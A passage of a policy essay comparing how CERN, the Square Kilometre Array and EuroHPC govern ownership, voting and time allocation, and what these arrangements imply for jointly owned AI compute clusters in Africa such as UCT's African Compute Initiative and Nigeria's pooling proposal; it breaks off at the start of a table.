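# What shared scientific megaprojects teach about governing jointly owned AI compute

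## Shared research facilities and the new African AI clusters

A shared research facility is a machine or laboratory, such as a particle accelerator or large telescope, that several states or institutions pay for together and that all their scientists can use. These facilities have rules, some of them seventy years old, on who owns the machine, who may work on it and what users may do with the results. African universities, governments and funders are now planning shared clusters of the specialised chips on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs, and they have to settle the same questions. Two older facilities, CERN and the Square Kilometre Array, offer the richest record of how others settled them.

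CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, lies on the border of France and Switzerland near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it by treaty in 1954, when physicists were leaving Europe for the United States and no single government in Western Europe could easily pay for an accelerator on the American scale. Membership has since about doubled. CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, sends protons round a 27-kilometre tunnel and collides them, and physicists search the debris for particles that exist only for an instant. They found the Higgs boson this way in 2012. A partial ring would not have worked, so the states had to build all of it together or go without.

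The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) consists of two radio telescopes under construction, one with nearly 200 dishes in South Africa's Karoo and the other with more than 130,000 small antennas in Western Australia. Computers combine the signals from many receivers so that they work like one far larger instrument. The SKA Observatory, an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Britain, is building both telescopes and will run them. Countries chose to build jointly partly because of the cost and partly because radio astronomers need land far from phones and transmitters, and many of the countries with the most astronomers have little of it. Eight other African countries joined the South African bid to host the telescope.

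### Compute, clusters and the GPU-hour

AI compute means the specialised chips, storage and networks on which people train and run AI models. The most important chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed it for computer graphics, and it became central to AI because it can do many calculations at once, as Bannier (2026) explains in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. A cluster is a set of servers, often with eight GPUs each, connected by a fast network to one another and to shared storage. Users usually log in remotely and submit a job, which is a program with a request for a certain number of GPUs for a certain time. Scheduling software starts the job when enough GPUs are free.

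A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a program predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), measures how wrong the prediction was, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the process from already trained parameters, using a much smaller body of data, such as clinic notes or text in isiZulu. Running a model, which engineers call inference, computes an answer without changing the parameters.

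Operators ration clusters in GPU-hours. A job that occupies eight GPUs for three days uses 8 × 72 = 576 GPU-hours. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A recent data-centre GPU sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so training a modest model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 33,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about three.

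That ratio of ten thousand to one explains a good deal about what African researchers can and cannot do now. A department with a single good server can adapt an existing model but cannot train a competitive one from scratch. In 2024, Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models.

### Africa's position in late 2026

Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centres, according to Boyd Chislett, an executive of the Cassava Technologies group, quoted in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026). The data-centre figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Chislett counted facilities rather than their electrical or computing capacity, and Cassava sells data-centre services.

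Researchers without a local machine can in principle rent one abroad, but *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) lists several obstacles. Cloud companies expect a bank card that works internationally, but credit card penetration in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 4.2% in the World Bank's 2021 data. Most people there pay by mobile money, which the big clouds barely support. Prices are in US dollars, so each devaluation of the naira or the cedi makes a GPU-hour more expensive in Lagos or Accra. The median round trip for a signal from an African user to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region takes 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. This delay hardly matters for an overnight training job, but it does for a speech service that has to answer in real time. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have data centres in South Africa, but Manouan and colleagues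 found the supply of cutting-edge GPUs in them limited, poorly documented or perhaps absent.

The largest single addition so far is a commercial site in Cape Town, which Cassava opened in 2026 and calls an AI factory. Cassava is a telecommunications and technology group founded by Strive Masiyiwa, and its shareholders include Google and Nvidia. ITWeb reported in May that the site was still weeks from full service, and Bannier reports that it held more than 2,000 GPUs by November. TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, placed the machine 36th in June 2026 and listed it with Nvidia H200 chips and 285,696 processor cores. If the cores were counted in the ranking's usual way for this chip, that comes to 248 servers of eight GPUs each, or 1,984 GPUs, which is consistent with the company's round figure.

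Two thousand GPUs running continuously for a year supply about 17.5 million GPU-hours. Training Meta's largest 2024 model would have occupied the entire site for some 21 months. The site is small for training a model of that size but very large for fine-tuning, and customers filled it faster than Cassava had expected. Cassava now talks of 40,000 GPUs across the continent by 2030, up from the 12,000 it planned a year earlier for facilities in five countries. Chislett put the power requirement for 40,000 at over 100 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and the rest of the building. At that rate, the 20 megawatts that Cassava has available for a second site in Johannesburg would power around 8,000. Ziaad Suleman, who runs the company in South Africa and Botswana, calls the 40,000 an aspiration that depends on customers and on how chip technology changes.

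Other private sites are appearing. Cassava and Vodafone Business have partnered on a facility in Egypt, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone Business and Cassava Technologies launch Egypt's first national AI factory*. In August 2026, three smaller firms in South Africa announced a cloud with more than 400 Nvidia GPUs. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) gives its expected performance as 7.2 exaflops. That is nominally about ninety times what TOP500 measured in Cape Town, but the figures aren't comparable because TOP500 measures high-precision arithmetic, while the vendors' total makes sense only for the lower-precision, faster arithmetic that AI models can use. It is safer to compare sites by the number and generation of their GPUs.

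Most university researchers cannot pay commercial rates, a gap the AI Skills and Compute Africa (AISCA) Foundation says it will fill. It launched in Kigali with seed money from Cassava. ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa’s AI compute gap* reports plans for compute grants to 25,000 innovators, and for computing resources and technical support for 10,000 researchers. The foundation did not announce how many GPU-hours it would provide, and without that figure the recipient numbers mean little. If Cassava gave away the whole Cape Town site for a year, which nobody expects, each of the 35,000 recipients would get 500 GPU-hours, or about two and a half days on an eight-GPU server. That is plenty for fine-tuning a small model once or twice, but it is an upper bound, at least until Cassava builds more, and Cassava, which supplies the hours, has other customers to serve.

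Nigeria has proposed something closer to the older scientific facilities. In October 2026 its government suggested that African countries pool their computing resources for work that none could manage alone, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*. Camara's fuller account, published in French in *Infrastructures IA*, relays Nigerian press reports that the plan would connect Nigeria's GPUs with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya. The director of Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics presented the plan on behalf of the communications minister at a conference in Abuja on 21 and 22 October, and argued that the four countries could together develop large language models that none of them could run alone. Build Conference's *Build Africa's Shared Compute & AI Infrastructure* names the Nigeria AI Collective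 as host, under the ministry's leadership, and lists the Ford Foundation and Luminate among the partners and sponsors. The proposal is still far from a treaty or a budget.

The four countries could pool their chips in two ways. They could lend each other time, so that a team in Dakar uses idle chips in Abuja. This looks feasible soon, because it needs little that is new beyond a common login and a way to track how much time each country uses. They could also join all their chips in one training run, which seems to be the kind of pooling meant in the language-model argument. That looks much harder. In an ordinary training run, the GPUs continually exchange corrections to the model's parameters over links inside one building. Some methods exchange corrections less often and so tolerate distance, but they still need dependable lines between the sites. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements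 in which nearly half of the traffic between African countries passed through exchange points outside the continent.

In March and April 2026, the Nairobi-based Science for Africa Foundation surveyed institutions to assess how ready they were to use such a pool. The survey drew 118 submissions from 28 countries, and *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*, by Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, analyses the 67 that were complete and consistent enough. Each institution graded itself from 0 to 3 on areas such as processors, GPUs, software, storage, connectivity, energy and governance. The weighted average was 1.20, which the foundation reports as a continental readiness of 40.1%.

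The headline number is less reliable than it looks. The foundation recruited through its own mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, so the 67 institutions are those it could reach and that were interested enough to answer. Universities with no research computing had less reason to reply, and their absence probably raises the average. The weighting lowers it, because ordinary processors and GPUs carry the highest weights and are among the areas where respondents scored worst. A different but equally defensible set of weights would have given a higher total. Because there were so few replies per country, the analysts also moved each national average towards the continental one, as if every country had sent five extra replies at that continental average. In a country with two real replies, those two therefore carry two sevenths of the weight. Korir and colleagues say that the data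 do not support a verified ranking of institutions.

The survey supports conclusions only about those who answered. Among them, GPUs, ordinary processors, software and connectivity were the weakest areas, and they tended to be weak together. Institutions reported import restrictions, high prices, slow procurement and a shortage of people who know how to run a GPU cluster. Connectivity problems seemed to lie in and around the campus rather than in the national research networks. The foundation invited all 67 respondents to an online discussion of the results, and nine came. They favoured regional facilities, provided that allocation, secure access and ownership were settled first.

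### The African Compute Initiative

The African Compute Initiative (ACI) at the University of Cape Town (UCT) is the project closest to a shared academic facility. The University of Cape Town (2026), in *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, announced it on 26 March 2026 as the continent's largest GPU-intensive cluster dedicated to AI research in a higher education institution. That description needs all its qualifiers because Cassava's machine is in the same city.

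The ACI is part of AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund together. The programme's £58 million covers all of AI4D, although press summaries can easily attach it to the cluster alone. IDRC's project record, *Africa Compute Initiative*, lists total funding of 8,373,900 Canadian dollars over 36 months, which is under a tenth of that sum at recent exchange rates. Some of this may not go to UCT, since the project covers access to rented cloud computing as well as a physical cluster. The two funders also pay for a social-science programme at UCT through the Mozilla Foundation. The record also mentions a project between IDRC and the United States Agency for International Development, which the US government dismantled in 2025.

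UCT's announcement does not give the number of GPUs. A server with eight current GPUs costs several hundred thousand US dollars, so a grant of this size would probably buy dozens of them, perhaps about a hundred, unless other donors add to it. The GPUs will go into the university's refurbished data centre with several petabytes of storage. They will run on OpenStack and Ceph, open-source programs that divide a pool of servers among users and spread data over many disks. University staff already use both to run ilifu, a research cloud for astronomers and biologists. UCT also plans to install solar panels, which are expected to generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year. At Cassava's 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, that would power about ten GPUs continuously.

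The university expects around 100 active users in the first year and aims for 300, across at least five institutions, by the end of the third. They will include its own students and staff, whose existing cluster is oversubscribed, and the AI4D laboratories and hubs that the two funders already support elsewhere in Africa. Researchers will sign in with credentials from their home institutions (federated login). Those with unreliable internet will be able to prepare a job, send it when they have a connection and collect the results later. The project will add four people to UCT's technical team, and colleagues in the university's computing service and its astronomy institute will help them. Four new posts are few for 300 users at five or more institutions, and training and user support will take much of the new staff's time, leaving less for security.

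UCT set a target of twelve months for the cluster to begin work, or about March 2027. The African Compute Initiative (ACI) held its first workshop in Cape Town on 7 and 8 May 2026. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) describes it as a working session rather than a formal launch. As of June, the organisers still had to refine the technical architecture, strengthen the governance model and establish how much demand there was. Participants also discussed how to divide time on the cluster fairly, and one speaker noted that definitions of fairness can conflict. Rob Simmonds of ilifu warned that a cluster loses most of its value in the first 18 months, and that getting a reliable system running quickly matters more than having the fastest one. Waiting a year for the ACI's rules to be negotiated would therefore use up much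 of the cluster's value, but rules are hard to impose after users have arrived.

The long-term plan is for the university to include the cluster in its normal cycle of computing equipment, possibly with fees from industry partners. UCT has also promised a toolkit so that other African universities can copy the model. For now, the ACI is one university's machine, funded by foreign public money, that researchers elsewhere may use. It is not jointly owned as CERN is, though it could become something similar. Universities that use the toolkit may well adopt the choices ACI staff make in the next few months.

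Some of those choices concern safety. Someone could use a cluster that can tune a speech recogniser for Luganda to tune a model that writes convincing fraud, and a thief with one student's password could use up that student's whole allocation. AI4D's stated purpose includes "safe and responsible AI development", so the funders have reason to ask what the university will do about these risks. It could vet users by checking who applicants are, where they work and what they intend to do. It could also monitor workloads, using anything from simple usage records to inspection of the jobs' content. Both take skilled people, and the ACI will have few. A foreign cloud company, a chipmaker or a funder could supply ready-made checks, but the supplier might then be able to decide which African researchers keep their accounts.

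Korir and colleagues argue for African computing capacity because institutions without it depend on external platforms and foreign-controlled data. Dependence here means that an outside party can stop, change or price an institution's use, and the institution has no workable substitute. Can a facility such as the ACI, or a regional pool like the one Nigeria has proposed, check its users and their work for safety without creating a new dependence in place of the one it was meant to end?

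## What it means to own a facility jointly

Several states or institutions own a facility jointly when they hold it together, with agreed shares, votes and duties. Owning a facility is different from funding, hosting or using it. A donor may pay for a machine without owning any of it. A university may house and run a machine that belongs to someone else, and the scientists who use it may have no say in its budget. Asking who can sell the machine or shut it down, who sets its rules, who covers a loss and who keeps any value left at the end helps identify the owners. In a jointly owned facility, a group holds these powers and duties, and a written agreement sets out how the group makes decisions.

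### The SKA Observatory

The SKA's founding treaty, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023), opened for signature in March 2019 and took effect in January 2021. Article 2 makes the Observatory a legal person that can sign contracts, buy and sell land and equipment, and go to court. Anything it buys therefore legally belongs to it, not to the member states. The states hold votes in its council, shares in the project and a claim on whatever is left if they ever close it.

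The Observatory also has privileges that an ordinary company lacks. Except in an emergency, police and inspectors need its management's permission to enter premises that it alone occupies. Its records, including computer data, are off limits wherever they are and whoever holds them. It pays no direct taxes, and no duty on substantial imports for official use, but national import and export controls still apply. An African compute body with the same terms would pay no duty on its GPUs but would still need an export licence if the supplier's government required one. It would also have to do most of its own safety checking, because the host country's police and inspectors would usually need permission to enter. Despite these privileges, the Observatory must not let anyone use its premises for unlawful activity, and it must cooperate with the authorities of its member states.

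Only states and international organisations can become Members, so a university takes part through its government. Existing Members must agree unanimously to admit a newcomer and can set its terms. In June 2026 the Observatory (SKAO) listed 14 Members, and South Africa was the only African one. The treaty also provides for Associate Members, which pay and receive shares but have no seat on the council. The council must keep their benefits below those of full Members.

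A Member's share is its portion of all the money committed to the project so far. *The Canadian SKA Regional Centre* (Brown, 2026) reports that Canada's share is 6%, for which its government budgeted up to 269 million Canadian dollars. Unless the council agrees otherwise, the share determines how much telescope time a Member's scientists can expect. Members must also normally pay the same proportion of operating costs as of construction costs, so no country can buy dishes and leave others to pay for running them. A compute cluster needs a rule like this even more, since donors are often more willing to pay for equipment than for electricity and staff.

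Each Member has one vote on most matters, whatever its share, and a decision needs two-thirds of those voting. A budget needs a two-thirds majority counted by Members and another counted by shares. If all 14 Members vote, any five can block a budget, however little they pay, and so can any group with more than a third of the shares.

The decisions that matter most to a small country require unanimity. These include the schedule of contributions, the agreements with host countries, and the first version of the policies on access, operations and procurement. Absent and abstaining Members do not count, so a country has to attend and vote against a proposal to block it. Once the policies exist, the council can change most of their provisions by a two-thirds majority. A small country therefore has the most bargaining power at the beginning, and much less if it joins late. Throughout, nobody can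 raise its contribution without its consent.

Hosting does not give a country an extra vote. Australia, South Africa and Britain each have a separate hosting agreement, which the whole council has to approve. If a host hands over existing equipment, it agrees on a value with the Observatory, and the council credits that value towards a later phase of construction. Unless the host negotiates better terms, the credit has value only if the Members build a later phase. A university that contributes a machine hall to a shared cluster would be better off asking for credit towards the first phase.

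Contributors also expect some of their money back as work. Under "fair work return", the contracts a Member's firms and institutes win should, over time, broadly match what the Member has committed, which makes the spending easier for a minister to defend. A telescope provides plenty of work to share, from dishes to software, but a GPU cluster provides much less because its largest single cost is likely to be chips from a foreign supplier. That leaves buildings, power, support and training for the owners' own firms.

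No Member can withdraw until January 2031, ten years after the treaty took effect. Withdrawal then takes twelve months, and the Member gets back neither its contributions nor any part of the assets. A Member that fails to pay receives a warning and then loses its vote, and the others can expel it if they all agree. If the Members unanimously dissolve the Observatory, they must first meet its obligations to the host countries, including the cost of dismantling the telescopes. They then divide any proceeds in proportion to what each has paid.

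### One state, one vote at CERN

CERN is also a treaty body with similar immunities. CERN (2017) lists staff, financial and safety rules among those it can adopt for itself. CERN differs from the SKA mainly in how it divides costs among its members. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in the version in force since 1971, the council sets contributions every three years according to each state's average net national income. The council may cap what any one state pays towards a programme and give relief to a state whose income per head is low. An SKA Member negotiates how much to commit and receives a matching share, whereas CERN's treaty does not tie scientists' use of the machines to what their state pays.

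Each state has one vote regardless of how much it pays, and a simple majority of those voting is enough unless the treaty provides otherwise. Budgets need two-thirds of those voting. New programmes, the scale of contributions and the choice of director-general need two-thirds of all members. Of the forms Africa might copy, this one gives a small contributor the most influence for its money.

States that join late pay a special contribution towards equipment the existing members have already bought, and the council uses the money to reduce those members' bills. This removes the temptation to wait until someone else has taken the risk. The rule would need adjusting for a compute cluster, because a fair entry fee for three-year-old GPUs is a small fraction of their original price.

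CERN is also more lenient with members that fall behind on their dues. A state loses its vote only when it owes more than its combined dues for the current and previous years, and the council can still let it vote if the state couldn't pay for reasons outside its control. African governments that earn in naira or cedis and pay for hardware in dollars would have good reason to ask for the same exception. The SKA's council also has some discretion, since it decides whether a Member has failed to meet its obligations, but the SKA treaty does not list hardship as an excuse.

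### Co-owned supercomputers in Europe

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is closer to what African planners have in mind, because it owns computers. Its members are the European Union, about thirty European states and two industry associations. Under the 2021 EU regulation that governs it, ownership depends on the type of machine. EuroHPC owns the most powerful supercomputers outright, and the Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running them. EuroHPC co-owns mid-range machines with public authorities in the host country or countries, and the Union pays up to 35% of the cost. EuroHPC can also share ownership of machines meant mainly for industry with a group of companies. The hosts or the companies pay the rest.

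Owner and operator are usually different bodies. A hosting entity, typically a supercomputing centre, runs the machine under a contract with EuroHPC and must report every January how much access time users received. Five years after a top-end machine passes its acceptance test, EuroHPC may sell it, scrap it or transfer it to the host, which pays the machine's remaining value. Members can leave on six months' notice. These periods suit equipment that ages quickly much better than the SKA's ten-year lock-in. EuroHPC also prevents the machines from concentrating in one place by making a country that already hosts one of the larger ones wait at least five years before it can bid for the next generation. A continental African scheme might want the same rule, given how much of the existing hardware is in South Africa.

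The European Union holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, even in decisions on mid-range machines, for which it pays about a third of the cost. When the board votes on buying or disposing of a particular machine, the states divide the other half in proportion to what each contributed to that machine, and a decision needs 75% of all votes.

In January 2026 the Union extended the scheme to much larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states at least match that. A consortium that can include private firms pays the rest and all the running costs. EuroHPC owns the Union-funded part for at least five years. The Union can instead promise to buy computing time of the same value and own nothing.

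These small stakes come with vetoes over important decisions. A body of representatives from the European Commission and the paying states must approve in advance any change in who ultimately controls the site, any move of critical equipment out of the Union and any significant change in the site's purpose. It must also approve access deals with outsiders that could threaten the Union's interests. An African government with a minority stake in a private cluster might get more from vetoes like these than from its shares, but it would need to invest enough for the company to agree to them. The Union and the states can together provide a third of the capital, so a government that offers 5% should expect fewer vetoes.

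To see how much the voting rules matter, suppose Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and Rwanda jointly owned a cluster and paid 60, 30, 7 and 3% of the cost, very roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. All four would vote. For the EuroHPC rule, suppose a development bank also joined and held half the votes, as the European Union does in EuroHPC.

| Rule | What a major decision needs | Who can pass it | Rwanda's influence |
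| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN (budgets) | Two-thirds of members | Any three countries | Equal to Nigeria's |
| SKA (budgets) | Two-thirds of members and two-thirds of shares | Nigeria and any two others | Equal to Kenya's |
| EuroHPC (buying or disposing of a machine) | 75% of votes | The bank and Nigeria | None |

Under CERN's rule, the three smaller countries could pass a budget over Nigeria's objection, even though Nigeria would pay most of it. Nigeria would probably refuse to join without a low cap on its contribution, and that cap would make the cluster smaller. The SKA's double majority looks better for this group, because Nigeria could block a budget but would need two partners to pass one. EuroHPC's rule gives the European Union half the votes, which works partly because most of the participating states are EU members. If a foreign bank or donor held that half, the four countries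 could not replace or sell their own machine without its consent.

### Pooling machines that stay national

The SKA treaty took effect 22 months after it opened for signature, and negotiating it had already taken time. Rob Simmonds estimates that a computing cluster loses most of its value in 18 months, so one bought on the day of the signing would have lost most of its value before the treaty created the organization that would own it.

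The SKA countries have a quicker arrangement for their own computing. The telescopes will eventually produce about 300 petabytes of data a year, too much for anyone to download, so astronomers will work on the data inside national and regional data centres that form the SKA Regional Centre Network (SRCNet). Each participating country provides its own centre, keeps the hardware, and pledges capacity to the network. The countries share control over how astronomers use that capacity.

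Under the arrangement set out in *SRC Network Vision and Principles* (Bolton, Breen and Chrysostomou, 2023), a country would keep the machines it pledges but give up most of its say over who uses them. Pledged capacity enters one global pool, which a central operations group allocates to research projects. The group may not reserve capacity for users from a particular country or institution. The whole pool has one acceptable-use policy, and each user needs only one account. Individual centres cannot choose which data they store. The operations group has no role in running the local data centres, though, and a centre's own security rules may sometimes override the network's.

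The simplest way to set each country's pledge is to match its share in the facility. Brown reports that Canada plans to do this with its 6% share in the Observatory. This works because the SKA treaty has already fixed the shares. Nigeria's proposed pool has no such treaty, so the four governments would have to agree on another measure, such as national income or the number of researchers.

SRCNet is still a prototype. By July 2026 it had nine test sites, none of them in Africa (de Boer, 2026, *SRCNet project overview*). In test campaigns the sites moved up to 150 terabytes a day, but large files were a problem. Long-distance transfers ran at about 30 megabytes a second, compared with 500 between nearby sites. At the slower rate, a terabyte takes more than nine hours. The legal arrangements are also unfinished, and de Boer's next steps include memoranda of understanding to "get something more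 than trust". SRCNet, the closest model for Nigeria's proposal, therefore seems to have no binding way yet to deal with a country that pledges machines and then withholds them.

Pooling appeals to small contributors because a country that pledges twenty GPUs gives its researchers a chance to use hundreds, and it still has the twenty if the pool collapses. By contrast, a Member that withdraws from the SKA Observatory keeps nothing. But a large contributor can withdraw from a pool just as easily, taking most of the GPUs with it, and a small country has no vote that could prevent this.

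### A donated cluster, a lease and Cirrus

The African Compute Initiative, which foreign donors fund and UCT will run, is not jointly owned so far. A grant agreement may leave the funders some rights over the equipment while the project lasts, but the published plans give no other university a share or a vote. Funders and partner institutions helped shape the project at the May workshop, as Thwani describes, but they were only consulted. To become joint owners, the partners would need an agreement that UCT could not change alone, which would stop it from, for example, reserving the GPUs for its own students in a busy year. Until then, a small university gets free computing and carries no financial risk, but it depends on UCT's goodwill.

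A lease is less clearly a form of joint ownership. If ten universities lease a cluster from a vendor, they jointly hold a contract. They can divide the hours and set conditions of use, but the vendor owns the machine and decides whether to renew and at what price. It would be misleading to call a one-year lease ownership. A five-year lease with guaranteed capacity is much closer to ownership, because the machine would have lost most of its value by the time the vendor got it back. For much the same reason, the gigafactory rules allow a long-term purchase of computing time in place of ownership, though they also include vetoes that few university leases are likely to contain.

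Many African organisations have weaker rights to the compute they use than a leaseholder would. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava would provide computing to several of the foundation's grantees, who work in eight African countries. The grantees use Cassava's machines, with the foundation as go-between. This may be what a small charity that doesn't want to run a data centre needs, but it is not a case of African users owning their compute.

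The most ambitious plan for shared ownership came from Cirrus, a private-sector initiative based at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. It grew out of a proposal by two scientists, one at Wits and one at a synchrotron laboratory in Brazil, who needed machine learning to handle their data. They began work on it in 2017, and Cirrus launched in 2019, according to Wits University's *Building Africa's AI initiative*. Under the plan described in Barrett's essay *Artificial intelligence for science in Africa*, from around 2022, some 15 to 25 multinational companies would hold the equity, and each would commit 7 to 20 million US dollars. That adds up to between 105 and 500 million. Wits would house the machines, and African universities would use them for free.

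The universities would take part through a separate body, the AI Africa Consortium. Wits University's *The AI Africa Consortium*, a brochure for prospective members, describes two tiers of membership. Upper-tier institutions get priority in using the machines and appoint "ambassadors", who can influence the consortium through an advisory network. Lower-tier institutions get access to many of the same resources. The brochure mentions no equity and no vote on the affairs of Cirrus itself for either tier.

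Barrett gives several reasons for having companies as owners. A large group would have varied interests, so no single firm could narrow the research to its own concerns. Private ownership would also shield Cirrus from changes of government and avoid South Africa's rules on intellectual property from publicly funded research, which Barrett regards as an obstacle to commercial use. Having twenty owners would prevent any one of them from dominating, but twenty multinationals may still share interests that African universities do not, such as recruiting the best graduates or keeping results private. Protection from politicians also means that no African government could step in if the owners lost interest.

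The plan seems never to have reached that point. In September 2021 the project's leader at Wits was still calling Cirrus an initiative that aimed to secure funding, according to Engineering News' *Wits invites research community to join consortium advancing AI use for Africa* (2021). When Barrett wrote, the next step was to appoint an investment bank to look for the founding companies. The consortium started some smaller activities, including training with free hardware kits, but there appears to be no public record of a founding company signing or of a Cirrus cluster operating. Barrett's essay predates the outcome, so the cause is uncertain. The price may have contributed, because the smallest stake was larger than the whole Canadian-recorded budget of the African Compute Initiative, and each buyer would have shared the machine with up to two dozen other companies and every university in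 the consortium.

If Cirrus had opened, it would have been a jointly owned facility whose main academic users owned none of it. Barrett proposed to divide the universities' time by a mix of peer review, lottery and equitable distribution. This plan was more carefully thought out than those of most compute projects, but the companies could have changed the mix at any time.

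## Who gets time on a shared machine

Access to a shared machine can be separate from ownership. Under the Cirrus plan, for example, African universities would have had free time but no ownership. The SKA's Members chose to tie the two closely. *SKA Observatory Access Policy* (Ball, 2023) defines access as using the Observatory's resources or benefiting from their use, and makes each Member's access proportional to its share in the project. A Member's access share is the portion of usable time credited to it.

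### How the SKA will allocate telescope time

*Access Rules and Regulations for the SKA Observatory* (Chrysostomou, Breen and Bourke, 2024) describes how the Observatory plans to allocate telescope time in yearly cycles, each beginning with a call for applications. Applicants need a registered account and must explain their scientific goal, why they need the SKA to reach it, how the telescope should observe and how they will process the data. Software rejects incomplete or impossible applications before anyone reads them. Observatory staff then check that each project is technically feasible and that the regional data centres could handle the data it produces.

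In the next step, merit review, expert judges rank the applications on scientific quality and feasibility. The Director-General appoints the judges to a time allocation committee, mainly for their expertise but with some regard to Members' shares, and may choose people from non-member countries. SKAO's *Science User Q&A* adds that the judges will probably not know who the applicants are. The committee recommends a number of hours for each project, marks the best projects as high priority and sends the Director-General a ranked list.

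Observatory staff first consider Members' shares after the projects have been ranked, when they turn the list into a programme for the year. They look for the greatest scientific impact while bringing each Member's time closer to its share. The Director-General then formally allocates the time and can change the programme later. Staff consider shares again when they schedule the observations. They first try to fit in every high-priority project, whoever leads it, then choose among the rest by merit and practicality, with some weight for Members that are below their share. Suppose there is room for one more project, and a British team ranks 41st and a Canadian team 44th. If Britain is above its share and Canada is below, the Canadian team may get the slot.

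The adjustment mostly affects projects near the cut-off, so it probably does little harm to the science in a typical year. The harm would grow if a Member's scientists applied rarely or ranked low year after year. The Observatory could then schedule weaker projects or let the Member fall short of its share. The rules don't specify which, and provide only that staff may consider "a more targeted intervention" if an imbalance lasts several cycles. A Member can also ask the council to have the Director-General correct the shortfall.

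Only a unanimous council can change the principle that access is proportional to share. The usual two-thirds majority can amend the provisions on open time, the portion for which scientists from both member and non-member countries can apply. The council has not yet decided how much time will be open, but the working assumption is 5%. It may limit how much open time goes to any one non-member country, and members can donate some or all of their own time to the open portion.

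Other facilities instead open a fixed number of hours to outsiders. EISCAT (2025), which operates radars in northern Scandinavia to study the upper atmosphere, offered 200 hours in 2026 to applicants from anywhere in the world on equal terms. A fixed number is safer for outsiders when a machine runs for fewer hours than usual, because a 5% share would shrink with the total.

Astronomers from non-Member countries may lead ordinary SKA projects but not the largest ones, called Key Science Projects, which are likely to need hundreds of hours each over several years. Up to about ten people lead each Key Science Project, and all must come from Member countries. Others can join the team if the leaders justify including them. South Africa is the only African Member, so an astronomer at a university in Ghana or Kenya cannot lead the work for which the telescopes will probably become best known, even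 though both countries joined the African hosting bid.

Nobody has yet used these rules. The first regular cycle should begin in 2030 for the Australian telescope and 2032 for the South African one, and SKAO's *Timeline to Science* puts the first Key Science observations three cycles later. As of November 2025 the Observatory was still drafting its detailed time-allocation policies.

### How the SKA counts a project's hours

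Most astronomy teams are international, so the Observatory needs a rule for which country's share a project uses. Under the current rule, which the council has yet to confirm, half of a project's hours count against the leader's country. The other half is divided equally among the remaining team members and counts against their countries. Hours assigned to scientists from non-member countries come out of open time.

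In a 100-hour project with a British leader and four other members (two British, one South African and one Ghanaian), the leader accounts for 50 hours and each of the others for 12.5. Britain is credited with 50 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 75 hours and South Africa with 12.5, while the Ghanaian member's 12.5 hours count as open time. If the South African led the same team, South Africa would be credited with 50 hours and Britain with 37.5.

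Outsiders can therefore use up open time without leading a project. Eight projects like the first one would use 100 hours of open time, all under British leaders. Hours are also divided by the number of people named on a project, regardless of how much work each does, so teams near the cut-off have a reason to add a colleague from a Member that is behind on its share. If a British leader had a single South African partner, half the hours would be attributed to South Africa, however little the partner did. Few teams may do this, but a compute facility that copied the rule should expect some to try.

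Scientists are credited to the country where they mainly work, regardless of nationality. A Ghanaian employed in Cape Town counts as South African and could presumably lead a Key Science Project, so the rule gives ambitious astronomers in non-member countries one more reason to leave.

The SKA measures each Member's use only by the time a telescope spends observing, although the observations also need a great deal of computing. Ten hours of observing that are easy to process count the same against a Member's share as ten hours that tie up the Observatory's computers for days. Chrysostomou and colleagues acknowledge that computing is now part of the instrument and ought to count. They kept the traditional measure for now because nobody yet knows how much computing each kind of observation will use, and they leave room to change it. A change would alter how much each Member appears to have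 used and apparently would not need a unanimous vote, so the counting method is less secure than the well-protected principle of proportional access.

National shares do not apply in the SKA's pooled regional data centres, the part of the project that most resembles a GPU cluster. SKAO plans to give each project team computing capacity according to its need, so a country's payment does not directly buy its scientists time there. Shares still have an indirect effect, because most teams will reach the pool by first winning telescope time.

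### Dividing a thousand GPUs

Suppose eight African institutions plan a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Repairs, failures and gaps between jobs leave it available 80% of the time, so it supplies 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.8 = 7,008,000 GPU-hours a year. Three of the institutions own it and pay 60%, 30% and 10% of the cost, while the other five pay nothing.

Under the SKA's rule with 5% open time, the owners first set aside 350,400 GPU-hours. They divide the remaining 6,657,600 in proportion to their contributions, which gives them 3,994,560, 1,997,280 and 665,760. The five non-contributors compete for the open time, and the owners may also apply. If the five won all of it in equal shares, each would have 70,080. Splitting all the GPU-hours equally among the eight would give each 876,000.

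| Rule | 60% owner | 30% owner | 10% owner | Each non-contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
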